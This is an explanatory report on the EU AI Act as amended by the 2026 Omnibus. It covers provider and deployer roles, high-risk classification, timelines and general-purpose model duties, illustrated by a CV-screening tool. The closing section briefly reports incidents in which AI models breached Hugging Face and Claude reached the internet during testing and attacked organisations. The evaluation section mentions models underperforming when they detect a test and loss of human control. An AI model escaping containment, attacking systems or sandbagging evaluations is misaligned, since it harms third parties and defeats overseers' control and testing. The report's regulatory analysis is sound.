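# Output accuracy, logging and human oversight of language model systems under the EU AI Act

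## What the Act requires, of whom and from when

The AI Act, officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, with the last major stage in August 2028. As a regulation, it binds companies directly in every member state. It also applies to companies elsewhere if they sell AI in the Union or if someone in the Union uses what their systems produce. In July 2026 the Union's legislators amended the Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus changed many of the dates, so earlier accounts of the Act need checking against the amended text.

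The Act imposes stricter requirements on riskier uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page describes four levels of risk: nine banned practices, such as social scoring; high-risk uses, which face demanding requirements; limited-risk uses; and the many remaining uses, which carry little or no risk. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models. It was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal; the Council and the Parliament added it during negotiations, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The Act therefore has separate rules for models and for systems, and most confusion about who must do what comes from mixing them up.

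### Models, systems and the companies behind them

In an invented example, a software company sells a recruitment tool that reads a CV, compares it with a job description and scores the candidate. The tool uses another firm's large language model to do the reading and comparing. An employer that has bought the tool puts 10,000 applications a month through it, and one of its recruiters looks at the scores and decides whom to interview.

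The language model is a general-purpose AI model, meaning it can do a wide range of tasks and developers can build it into many different products. The tool built around the model, with its prompts, data sources, software and interface, is an AI system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces Article 3 with the changes marked. The article defines an AI system as one that runs on a machine with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Recital 97 adds that a model is a component and is not a system on its own.

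This distinction matters in practice because much of what determines a candidate's score lies outside the model. If the tool scrambles two-column CVs before the text reaches the model, or if the prompt gives too much weight to years of experience, the scores will be wrong however good the model is.

Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. The example therefore has two providers, one of the tool and one of the model. In this report, "provider" means the company that sells the tool, and the other firm is called the "model supplier". The employer is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. The recruiter acts for the employer and has no separate legal role.

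These roles depend on what a company does. If the employer had built the tool itself and used it in-house under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer and have the duties of each.

The split between supplier and provider also affects who supervises them. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models. Under Article 75 as amended, it is also the sole supervisor of most systems that come from the same company or corporate group as their model. In the example the two firms are unrelated, so the AI Office supervises the model supplier and a national market surveillance authority supervises the tool.

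### Logs, oversight and accuracy

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their life. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Article 15 requires them to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life.

These requirements apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists the logging rule in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which covers requirements for high-risk AI systems. Articles 14 and 15 are in the same section. A system is high-risk if Annex III lists its use or if it is connected with a regulated product under Annex I. There are tests and exceptions, but the Commission's overview includes CV-sorting software for recruitment among its examples of high-risk systems, so the software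 company would need a very good argument that its system is not high-risk.

The model inside the tool doesn't need an Article 12 log or an Article 14 stop button, but its supplier must provide documentation and information. The three articles also don't cover an ordinary chatbot, even one that runs on the same model as the CV tool. A chatbot's provider has lighter duties, under the transparency rules in Article 50. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's note on those rules, points out that they have applied since 2 August 2026 to products that talk to users, whether or not the products are high-risk. If the software company adds a chat window where candidates can ask about the vacancy, it must already make sure that candidates know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious, even though the high-risk rules for the scoring are still a year away.

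Articles 12, 14 and 15 set requirements for the product, so they apply primarily to the provider. The employer's duties are mostly in Article 26. The employer must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people, and retain any logs it controls.

### A product-safety law

The legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) describes the Act's high-risk provisions as product-safety obligations, very different from those in the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. The EU has long regulated toys, lifts and medical devices in this way. The law sets a general requirement, European standards bodies work out the technical detail, and the manufacturer shows before the first sale that its product complies.

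Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no percentage. A single figure would be hard to set because the article covers tools that rank job applicants as well as software that helps surgeons. A provider would look to a standard for details such as how to choose a measure of accuracy and how to test it. If the provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard whose reference the Commission has published in the Official Journal, the system is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement.

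A provider shows that a high-risk system meets the requirements of Section 2 through a conformity assessment. The provider writes technical documentation for the specific system, carries out the assessment and signs a declaration. According to Recital 43 of the Omnibus, outside assessors' work under Annex III currently concerns only biometric systems, so no outside body needs to examine the CV tool before it goes on sale. If authorities check the tool later, they will ask for the technical documentation.

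The obligations apply during development, and Data Protection Report warns that they will be harder to meet once a product is on the market. Logging is the clearest example. If the tool never recorded which version of the model scored which candidate, that information cannot be recovered later.

### The dates, and why they moved

| Date | What starts to apply | Whom it affects in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
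| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models | Model supplier |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; most other rules, including Article 50 | Model supplier; software company, if the tool talks to candidates |
| 2 August 2027 | End of the grace period for models released before 2 August 2025 | Model supplier, if its model is that old |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses in Annex III | Software company and employer |
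| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products under Annex I | Nobody |

The model supplier's duties thus existed for a year before anyone could enforce them. The chapter on penalties took effect in August 2025, except for Article 101, which allows fines against providers of general-purpose models. The law firm Reed Smith dates the formal start of enforcement to 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, includes a grace period for older models. If a company builds on a model from before August 2025, the model's supplier may therefore not yet have the documentation that newer models need.

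The high-risk rules for Annex III should have started on 2 August 2026 and those for Annex I a year later. The Omnibus pushed them back by sixteen and twelve months. It did so at the last minute. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a longer companion piece, the Commission made its proposal in November 2025, the Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. (The Parliament's research briefing gives 29 May as the date of adoption, a month before the Council's vote. Official-looking sources get these dates wrong too.)

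In recital 40, the European Union gives two main reasons for the delay, and the evidence supports both. One is that the standards were late. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025, and it later extended the deadline to August 2025. The European Parliament's researchers report that CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, and were still working on the rest. Providers therefore still have no finished standard to consult on what "appropriate" accuracy means.

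The other reason is that member states were late in designating their national authorities, which they had to do by 2 August 2025. About a year later, FPF reviewed the Commission's list and found notified contact points for Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania, and provisional entries for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. Companies in most member states could not use that list to find out whom to ask about a CV tool.

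In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the delay solves nothing. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are largely cosmetic and only give the EU more time. One can reject her view of the burden and still accept that the Act's substance has hardly changed. The Omnibus left the wording of Articles 12, 14 and 15 alone, so providers who began preparing for 2026 have not wasted that work.

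The extra time is also useful only if the standards arrive before it runs out. The amended Article 113, which contains the timetable, sets fixed dates that do not depend on the standards. Recital 40 says that the Commission should have supporting measures ready in due time, but a recital creates no obligation that a company could enforce. If the standards are delayed again and the legislators do not intervene a second time, the software company will have to comply in December 2027 based on its own reading of the law.

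### Duties outside the postponed sections

The postponement is narrower than the usual summary, "the high-risk rules are delayed", would suggest. Article 113 moves Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for systems, and the obligations of providers, deployers and others in the supply chain. Several duties that concern high-risk systems are in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus did not move them:

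- Article 72 requires the provider to monitor how the system performs once customers are using it.
- Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, as a rule within 15 days of learning of them. For a CV tool the likeliest incident is a breach of the law that protects fundamental rights, such as discrimination against a group of applicants.
- Article 86 gives a person affected by certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output a right to an explanation from the deployer. In the example that could be a rejected candidate.

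Formally, these articles have applied since 2 August 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, is in Section 1 and will not apply to the CV tool until 2 December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether the software company has to report a discrimination incident today.

Published guides disagree on when incident reporting starts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, runs a widely used but unofficial website of the Act. Its *Article 73* page still gives 2 August 2026 for incident reporting, although its *Article 12* page, on logging, has the new dates. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, has incident reporting start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, together with the classification rules and the duties of providers and deployers.

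The central bank's reading seems the better one. Until Article 6 applies, no system is legally high-risk, so a duty that binds only providers of high-risk systems applies to nobody. The transitional rule in Article 111(2) supports this. Under that rule, the whole Regulation, not just Chapter III, applies to systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start only if their design later changes significantly. The deadline for guidance is weaker evidence for the same reading. The amended Article 72, as set out in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. That date makes more sense if the monitoring duty starts three months later than if it started thirteen months earlier.

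There is still a reasonable argument for the earlier date. The legislators named the postponed sections precisely, and they rewrote part of Article 72 in the same law without giving it a new date. A national authority, or a lawyer for a rejected candidate, could argue that they left it out deliberately. The Commission could settle the point in its guidance on Article 73, which has been available in draft since September 2025 but was not final when FPF reviewed it in the summer of 2026.

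The software company would be wise to plan for December 2027 and set up the incident procedure now. The procedure needs little more than a record of complaints, a person who decides whether a complaint is a serious incident, and the address of the national authority. The employer should be able to tell a candidate how it used the score in its decision. Data protection law already covers the 10,000 applications it handles each month, and the Omnibus did not postpone that.

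## Deciding whether a system is high-risk and who is its provider

The duties that start in December 2027 apply to the software company only if its CV tool is high-risk. The company has to judge this itself, because no authority classifies products before they go on sale. Article 6 contains the test, and the fullest guide to it is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which has almost 150 pages on Annex III, including dozens of examples of products that are high-risk and products that are not.

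The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for its high-risk guidelines (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*) and published a draft on 19 May. It extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) still described the document as a draft at the end of July, and no final version had appeared by early December.

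Even the final text will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy expects market surveillance authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a company that departs from it should write down its reasons.

### The order of the questions

For a stand-alone product such as the CV tool, the provider has four questions to answer:

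1. What is the system's intended purpose?
2. Does Annex III list that use?
3. If so, does one of the four exceptions in Article 6(3) apply?
4. Does the system profile people? If it does, none of the exceptions is available.

(Systems connected with regulated products under Annex I have a separate test, and these exceptions do not apply to them.)

Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as specified in the instructions for use, the sales materials, the provider's statements and the technical documentation. A modest description in one of these is therefore not enough to settle the purpose. If the software company describes its product as a CV organiser in the manual but promises on its website that the product will find the five best candidates, the website counts too.

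Annex III has eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice, each with a closed list of uses. To be high-risk under Annex III, a system must have one of these uses as part of its purpose; working in the area is not enough. Point 4(a) covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. The European Commission reads this broadly, to include systems that appreciably influence the decision, for example by scoring or ranking candidates, even if they don't determine who gets the job.

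The answer to the second question is the same even if the software company's tool only advises and a recruiter always decides. In the Commission's view, human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway. A provider can use human involvement only at the third question, as evidence that the system's own task is minor.

### The four exceptions

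To be exempt, a system needs to meet only one of the conditions in Article 6(3), and there is no further test of whether it is risky. However, the European Commission interprets the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also interprets them in light of the general principle that an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

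- **A narrow procedural task.** Examples are converting documents into structured data, detecting duplicates, scheduling interviews, or checking a lawyer's membership number against the official register. Scoring or ranking goes beyond this, and so does labelling documents as more or less useful.
- **Improving the result of finished human work.** The person must have completed the work, and the system may refine the result without materially changing it. A tool that tidies the wording of an interviewer's report would probably qualify. A tool that proposes a different verdict would not.
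- **Detecting patterns in past decisions.** An employer could use such a system to look for bias in anonymised records of earlier hiring. The system must not replace or influence a completed assessment without proper human review.
- **A preparatory task.** The system does something before the assessment begins, such as indexing files or finding the relevant rules. It may supply general information, but a recommendation on the individual case is too much.

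A system that profiles people cannot use any of the four exceptions. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work or their reliability. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any judgement about them. The people profiled need not be the candidates. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that looks for deviations from an employer's earlier recruitment decisions could fit the exception for patterns, but it loses the exception because it also evaluates the recruiters who conducted the interviews.

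A provider that claims an exception must document its assessment before sale. The Commission expects the document to cover the system's intended purpose, the Annex III use it falls under, the exception claimed and why it applies, and why the system does not profile anyone. An authority can ask for the document at any time. The provider must also register the system in a public EU database.

The Omnibus shortened the database entry by deleting points 7 and 9 of Annex VIII, Section B. In the 2024 text, these were a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and a list of the member states where the system was available. An employer can still look up which exception a supplier has claimed, as the Commission encourages deployers to do, but will have to ask the supplier for the grounds.

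### Four uses of a language model

The CV-screening tool is easy to classify as high-risk. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include almost the same product, which compares CVs with job descriptions and gives recruiters scores, rankings or labels such as "high fit". The recruiters can override the results, but the scores are a primary input to their decision. The tool also profiles people, since a suitability score evaluates how well a person is likely to do a job. It would therefore be high-risk even if the software company persuaded an authority that scoring was only preparatory.

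A tool that only reformats CVs should be exempt. The Commission gives the example of a system that recognises and organises the information in CVs and stores it in a database that recruiters can search. (The draft calls this a narrow procedural task but cites point (d), which is the exception for preparatory tasks. Both can apply to the same task, so a provider would do well to claim both.)

Keeping a language model to reformatting is difficult. A conventional parser copies dates and job titles into fields, but a language model producing a clean one-page version of a CV must select what to leave out, and it may describe a candidate's experience as "extensive" or "limited". That is an evaluation of the candidate, which the exemption doesn't cover. The provider should restrict the output to fixed fields and test whether the model adds or drops anything.

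The search function needs similar care. One sourcing tool that the Commission counts as high-risk lets recruiters enter criteria, such as years of experience, and returns a shortlist. It is not clear exactly how this differs from a searchable CV database with good filters, and the final guidelines should explain the difference. A cautious provider would have the database return every record that meets the filter, in a neutral order, and leave the matching to the recruiter.

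The software company also can't avoid the high-risk classification by selling a reformatter and a scorer as two modules. The Commission assesses split systems as a whole if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, so a reformatter that feeds the scorer is part of a high-risk system.

Whether a general assistant is high-risk when a recruiter asks it to rank applicants depends on what its provider has told customers. In the general part of the draft, the European Commission says that if the terms, manuals and marketing present a system as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising shows recruiters ranking candidates with the assistant. If the provider clearly excludes candidate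 evaluation in all its materials, the assistant is not high-risk, and the recruiter is using it outside its intended purpose.

This is the most contestable part of the draft. Taken literally, it would make a general chatbot high-risk whenever its provider failed to exclude recruitment, credit scoring and the other foreseeable uses in Annex III. But Article 3(12) refers to the use that the provider specifies, and a provider that never mentions recruitment has not obviously specified it. The Act also has a separate concept, reasonably foreseeable misuse, for what customers will predictably do outside the intended purpose.

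The best argument for the Commission's reading is that a company selling a product for every office task is also selling it for recruitment, and that providers could otherwise avoid the rules by describing their products vaguely. This seems right for an assistant sold to personnel departments but less convincing for one sold to the general public. Providers of general assistants have good reason to state now which uses they exclude, whichever reading prevails.

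The problem of split systems also arises when one agent has many functions. Suppose an agent collects applications from an inbox, files the CVs, proposes whom to interview, books the interviews and sends the emails. The European Commission would exempt separate products for filing, scheduling and acknowledging applications. But it treats agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose as a single system, so proposing whom to interview makes the whole agent high-risk.

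Read literally, a later paragraph of the draft goes further and removes a component's exemption if it belongs to a complex interconnected system such as an agent, whatever the agent's purpose. An agent that only booked interviews might then be high-risk too. The Commission is very unlikely to have meant this, since it exempts interview scheduling. The narrower reading, which depends on the agent's purpose, makes more sense. Under it, a provider can keep the filing and scheduling out of the high-risk system if they are genuinely separable, operate independently and contribute nothing to the choice of candidates.

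### How a firm becomes the provider

Article 25(1) can move the provider's obligations to another company. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes them on if it does one of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A staffing agency would do this by selling the CV tool under its own brand, although it could agree with the software company to divide the obligations differently.
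- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk. The employer might do this by reworking the CV tool to rate personality from cover letters. Whether replacing the language model counts is a harder question.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk. The article expressly includes general-purpose AI systems.

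The last of these is the most likely to surprise an employer. Suppose the employer never buys the CV tool because it already pays for a general chatbot. Someone in the personnel department writes a prompt for scoring each CV from 0 to 100 against a job description. The prompt works well enough that the department saves it as a shared assistant, and soon all 10,000 applications a month go through it.

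If the chatbot's provider clearly excluded recruitment, the chatbot was not high-risk when the employer subscribed to it. The assistant is high-risk because it does the same job as the CV tool. The employer becomes a provider by changing the purpose, even though it has not altered the model or written any code, because Article 25(1) requires only a change of purpose here. The employer arguably also meets the basic definition of a provider, since it has built a system out of a chatbot and a prompt.

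The employer would then have a provider's duties as well as a deployer's. It might have to meet them without the chatbot company's help, because a clear exclusion also releases that company from the duty to assist.

If, however, the chatbot's provider advertises it for screening candidates, the chatbot is already high-risk and that provider has the obligations that come with providing a high-risk system. The employer remains a deployer unless its prompt amounts to a substantial modification. Because the employer's legal role depends partly on the provider's terms and marketing, the employer should keep dated copies of both.

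It is less clear whether a recruiter gives the chatbot a new purpose by pasting in three CVs one afternoon and asking which is best. Doing this once is arguably just misuse, but doing it for every vacancy is hard to distinguish from using the saved prompt. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the point. In the meantime, an employer that is not prepared to take on a provider's duties needs an internal rule against ranking candidates with the chatbot.

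### Systems already on the market

A company that sells its system early may avoid the high-risk rules for years. Under Article 111(2), as amended by the Omnibus, an Annex III system sold or put into service before 2 December 2027 is exempt from those rules until its design changes significantly. The Commission's draft guidelines still give the old cut-off, 2 August 2026. The bans in Article 5 still apply to such systems.

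If the CV tool qualifies under this rule, the employer, as deployer, would also have no duties under Article 26, and a rejected candidate could not demand an explanation under Article 86. Data protection law would still apply.

Recital 39 extends this protection to later copies, based on the date when the first unit of the same "type and model" lawfully went on the market. If the software company sells the tool to one employer in November 2027, it can sell the same design to others in 2029 without a conformity assessment. The concept of a unit fits physical products such as lifts better than online software, where every customer may use the same running copy and the provider can change it overnight.

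The legislators did not define a significant change in design. Under the recital, the protection lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged" and ends with a significant change, which leaves the status of small corrections unclear. Since the article itself ends the protection only after a significant change, fixing a display error should not end it, but a new method of calculating the scores very likely would.

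Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. The software company therefore has to plan for that date if it markets its tool to city councils. A tool made only for private employers has no equivalent deadline.

### Whether too much escapes

The objection to the exceptions is that providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. The software company has a commercial interest in finding that its product is exempt, an authority sees the reasoning only if it asks for it, and the public database no longer includes a summary. Article 111(2) creates a different problem by rewarding a company for launching before the deadline and then leaving the design alone, even if a redesign would make the scores more accurate.

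The reply on the exceptions is fairly strong. Article 80 lets authorities re-examine a provider's classification, order the provider to comply, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. The profiling rule also keeps most tools that evaluate people out of the exceptions. The compliance company Modulos thinks the draft guidelines extend the high-risk category in some areas further than Annex III suggests at first glance, but adds that many support tools remain outside it. The exempt tools in the recruitment examples are support tools that verify credentials, organise CVs, schedule interviews, acknowledge applications or audit old decisions, and none of them evaluates a current candidate.

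A provider that claims an exception has to document and register it, but a provider that concludes its system was never within Annex III has to do neither. The European Commission says that tools that only present facts about candidates may fall outside the recruitment category. If a provider wrongly decides that its tool is one of these, the database will have no entry for authorities to check, so they will probably depend on complaints to find the mistake.

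Article 111(2) is harder to defend. The European Union justifies it in recital 39 by the need to give providers enough time and clarify the rules for existing products, and there is some merit in not requiring every old system to pass an assessment on the same day. Language model products also change often, so few are likely to keep the same design for long. But a provider may be slow to admit that a change was significant, and Article 111(2) does not require it to report one. For private employers, the exemption could then continue indefinitely.

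An employer that buys a CV tool in 2028 should therefore ask when that version first went on the market and what has changed since. If the tool is exempt because of its age, the employer can still require logs, accuracy figures and oversight functions in the contract.

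## What makers of general-purpose models must test, document and report

The Chapter V duties of the firm that supplies the CV tool's language model are already in force. They mainly concern documentation, copyright and, for the most advanced models, large-scale risks. The chapter has no equivalent of the logging rule in Article 12. It also sets no minimum accuracy, so a supplier that meets these duties can lawfully sell a model that misreads one CV in ten.

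The likely reason is that a general-purpose model has no single task on which to count errors. The same model may read CVs well but translate contracts badly. The tool does have a specific task, so the software company has to meet the accuracy requirement with whatever model it has chosen. Logging is similar, because the supplier receives a prompt and returns text but doesn't know that the text became a candidate's score, or whether the recruiter followed it.

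### Documentation for every model

According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, every supplier must keep technical documentation that covers the model's training, testing and evaluation results. The AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation. The software company can't request it, but receives separate information under Annex XII. The supplier must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

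Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the file. Section 1 applies to all suppliers. As reproduced on Prighter's *Annex XI* page, it first requires a general description of the model, covering its intended tasks, the kinds of system developers can build it into, its acceptable-use policies, release date, architecture and number of parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training). The supplier must also describe the training process, data, computing power and energy consumption.

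Section 2 applies only to models with systemic risk. It also requires the supplier to describe in detail how it evaluated the model and to give the results. In the version that the data protection consultancy DATUREX reproduces, the supplier can use public test protocols or other methods. The supplier must give its criteria and metrics, explain how it identified the model's limitations, and describe any adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model fail or misbehave.

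Article 53 requires every supplier to document the results of its evaluation, but Annex XI lists evaluation results only in Section 2, which covers models with systemic risk. The supplier of a smaller model must therefore record some results, with no rule on which tests to run. On a narrow reading, a few scores on English-language benchmarks would be enough, even if employers will use the model to read CVs in Polish.

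Under Article 53(2), suppliers don't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on their model if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters, architecture and usage information public. This exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. If the software company has built its tool on a small open model, it may have to find out for itself what those documents would have covered.

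### The training-compute thresholds

A supplier's duties depend largely on how much computation was used to train its model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic calculations such as multiplications. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text, though this threshold is only indicative. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

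A common estimate of training compute is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes to about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the first threshold and far below the second. With 400 billion parameters and the same data, the result is about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the supplier has the full set of duties.

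The supplier must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has reached or will reach the higher threshold. The supplier can argue that the model still poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

Training compute is a poor guide to a model's accuracy. A recent small model may read CVs better than an older one trained with twenty times as much compute, and the smaller model's supplier will still have the lighter duties. The thresholds are meant to identify powerful models, so a buyer shouldn't treat "systemic risk" as a sign of good or bad quality.

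A company that modifies a model can become a model provider. The guidelines set the threshold at one third of the original model's training compute. If the software company fine-tunes the model on a few hundred thousand CVs, it will use only a tiny fraction of the original compute, so it will remain only a system provider.

### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 adds four duties, set out on activeMind.legal's *Article 55* page. The supplier must evaluate the model using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

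The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the Union market and can spread at scale through the products built on them. The supplier's tests are therefore mostly about large-scale dangers. The fullest guide to them is the Safety and Security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the voluntary code that suppliers can use to show compliance. Its signatories must always examine four risks:

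- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

A supplier could test thoroughly for all four without ever giving the model a CV.

Ordinary errors come into the assessment of systemic risk only indirectly. Samwald and colleagues list discriminatory bias, unreliable performance and a tendency to "hallucinate" (present false information as true) among the possible sources of systemic risk. If thousands of employers used tools built on one model, and that model marked down CVs with career breaks, the effect on applicants across the Union could be large enough to count as a systemic risk.

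The supplier could reply that weaker models have the same bias, so the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities. That is a fair reading of the definition of systemic risk, and it means Article 55 is unlikely to require routine accuracy tests for recruitment. Even so, a supplier that knows of a serious bias would be unwise to leave it out of the assessment.

### How good the evaluations must be

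The Act doesn't explain in any detail what makes an evaluation good enough. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Safety and Security chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers of the most advanced models to test and secure them.

Signatories commit to evaluations that are internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. An evaluation is internally valid if its result is correct for the test itself, for example because the sample was large enough and the test questions weren't in the training data. It is externally valid if its result is a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. It is reproducible if other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

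A test can also underestimate a model, so signatories must try to bring out its full abilities, for instance by improving the prompts or giving it tools. They must also minimise the risk that the model underperforms because it has detected the test. The test conditions should match the model's expected use, including in products that the supplier knows developers plan to build on it.

The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate time for most evaluations, and suggests that evaluators have a doctorate, have developed a recognised evaluation method or have three years of relevant work experience. Independent external evaluators must take part unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the supplier has searched early and found nobody suitable.

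The results go into a Model Report, which the supplier must normally give to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. For each relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, so that officials can check the supplier's interpretation of the scores. The supplier must normally update the report every six months for its most capable models.

There are two weaknesses for a buyer such as the software company. The supplier sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, although it must justify them and include a safety margin. It also has to publish a summary of the report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the company may never see the evaluations.

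### Incident deadlines and records

Article 55 requires suppliers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", which could mean almost anything. The Code has fixed deadlines, counted from the day the supplier learns that its model was involved:

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Deadline for the first report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
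| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The same deadlines apply if the supplier has reasonable grounds to suspect that the model was the cause. The supplier must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must include a root-cause analysis describing the outputs that led to the harm and the inputs that produced them.

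What counts as a serious incident is less clear. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in its *EU AI Act* note, lists the criteria for reporting among the questions that the Code leaves unanswered. The Act's own definition refers to an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*, and the draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) expressly excludes incidents involving models with systemic risk. Signatories therefore have precise deadlines for reporting serious incidents but must partly define for themselves what those incidents are.

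If the model's bias leads the CV tool to reject older applicants, the supplier may have to report the discrimination within 15 days of finding out. But it will probably find out only if someone tells it. The Code therefore has suppliers inform companies that build on their models, and other third parties, about any direct reporting channels. The software company should find its supplier's channel before an incident occurs.

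Suppliers that follow the Code must keep incident records for at least five years. They must keep the additional documentation on the model, including descriptions of evaluations and safety measures, for at least ten years after release. Neither period applies to a record of every prompt and answer. The Code lists "privacy-preserving logging" only as one of eleven examples of how to monitor a model after release.

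Even so, a supplier would struggle to write the root-cause analysis without some record of inputs and outputs. Samwald and colleagues point out in a recital that information about an incident may be lost or overwritten before the supplier hears of it. The software company still can't count on the supplier to have a copy of what the model produced for a particular candidate eighteen months ago.

### Signatories and other suppliers

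The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the documentation and copyright duties. As of January 2026, Meta was the best-known company to have refused, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either.

A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties. Under Article 53(4), it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a reproduction of the amended rules, has the same provision for models with systemic risk. The Commission's 2025 guidelines warn that such a company may receive more requests for information. They also suggest that it compare its measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps, which in practice makes the voluntary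 Code the benchmark for non-signatories too.

The Code states that adherence isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Only a harmonised standard would give suppliers a legal presumption of compliance, to the extent that it covered their duties. For the software company, a supplier's signature on the Code is a good sign that documentation exists, but it is no evidence that the model reads CVs accurately.

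### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to act through the AI Office to request information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a supplier to correct problems or reduce risks. It can also fine suppliers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

Outsiders can help the AI Office find cases. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel for whistleblowers and a separate one for companies that build systems on a model and want to report its supplier. The software company could use the second if its supplier refused to provide the required documentation. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, but the office's own staff is small. Agence Europe, a news agency,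 reported before the enforcement powers took effect that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety.

The first known inquiries concern OpenAI and Anthropic, as Euronews originally reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

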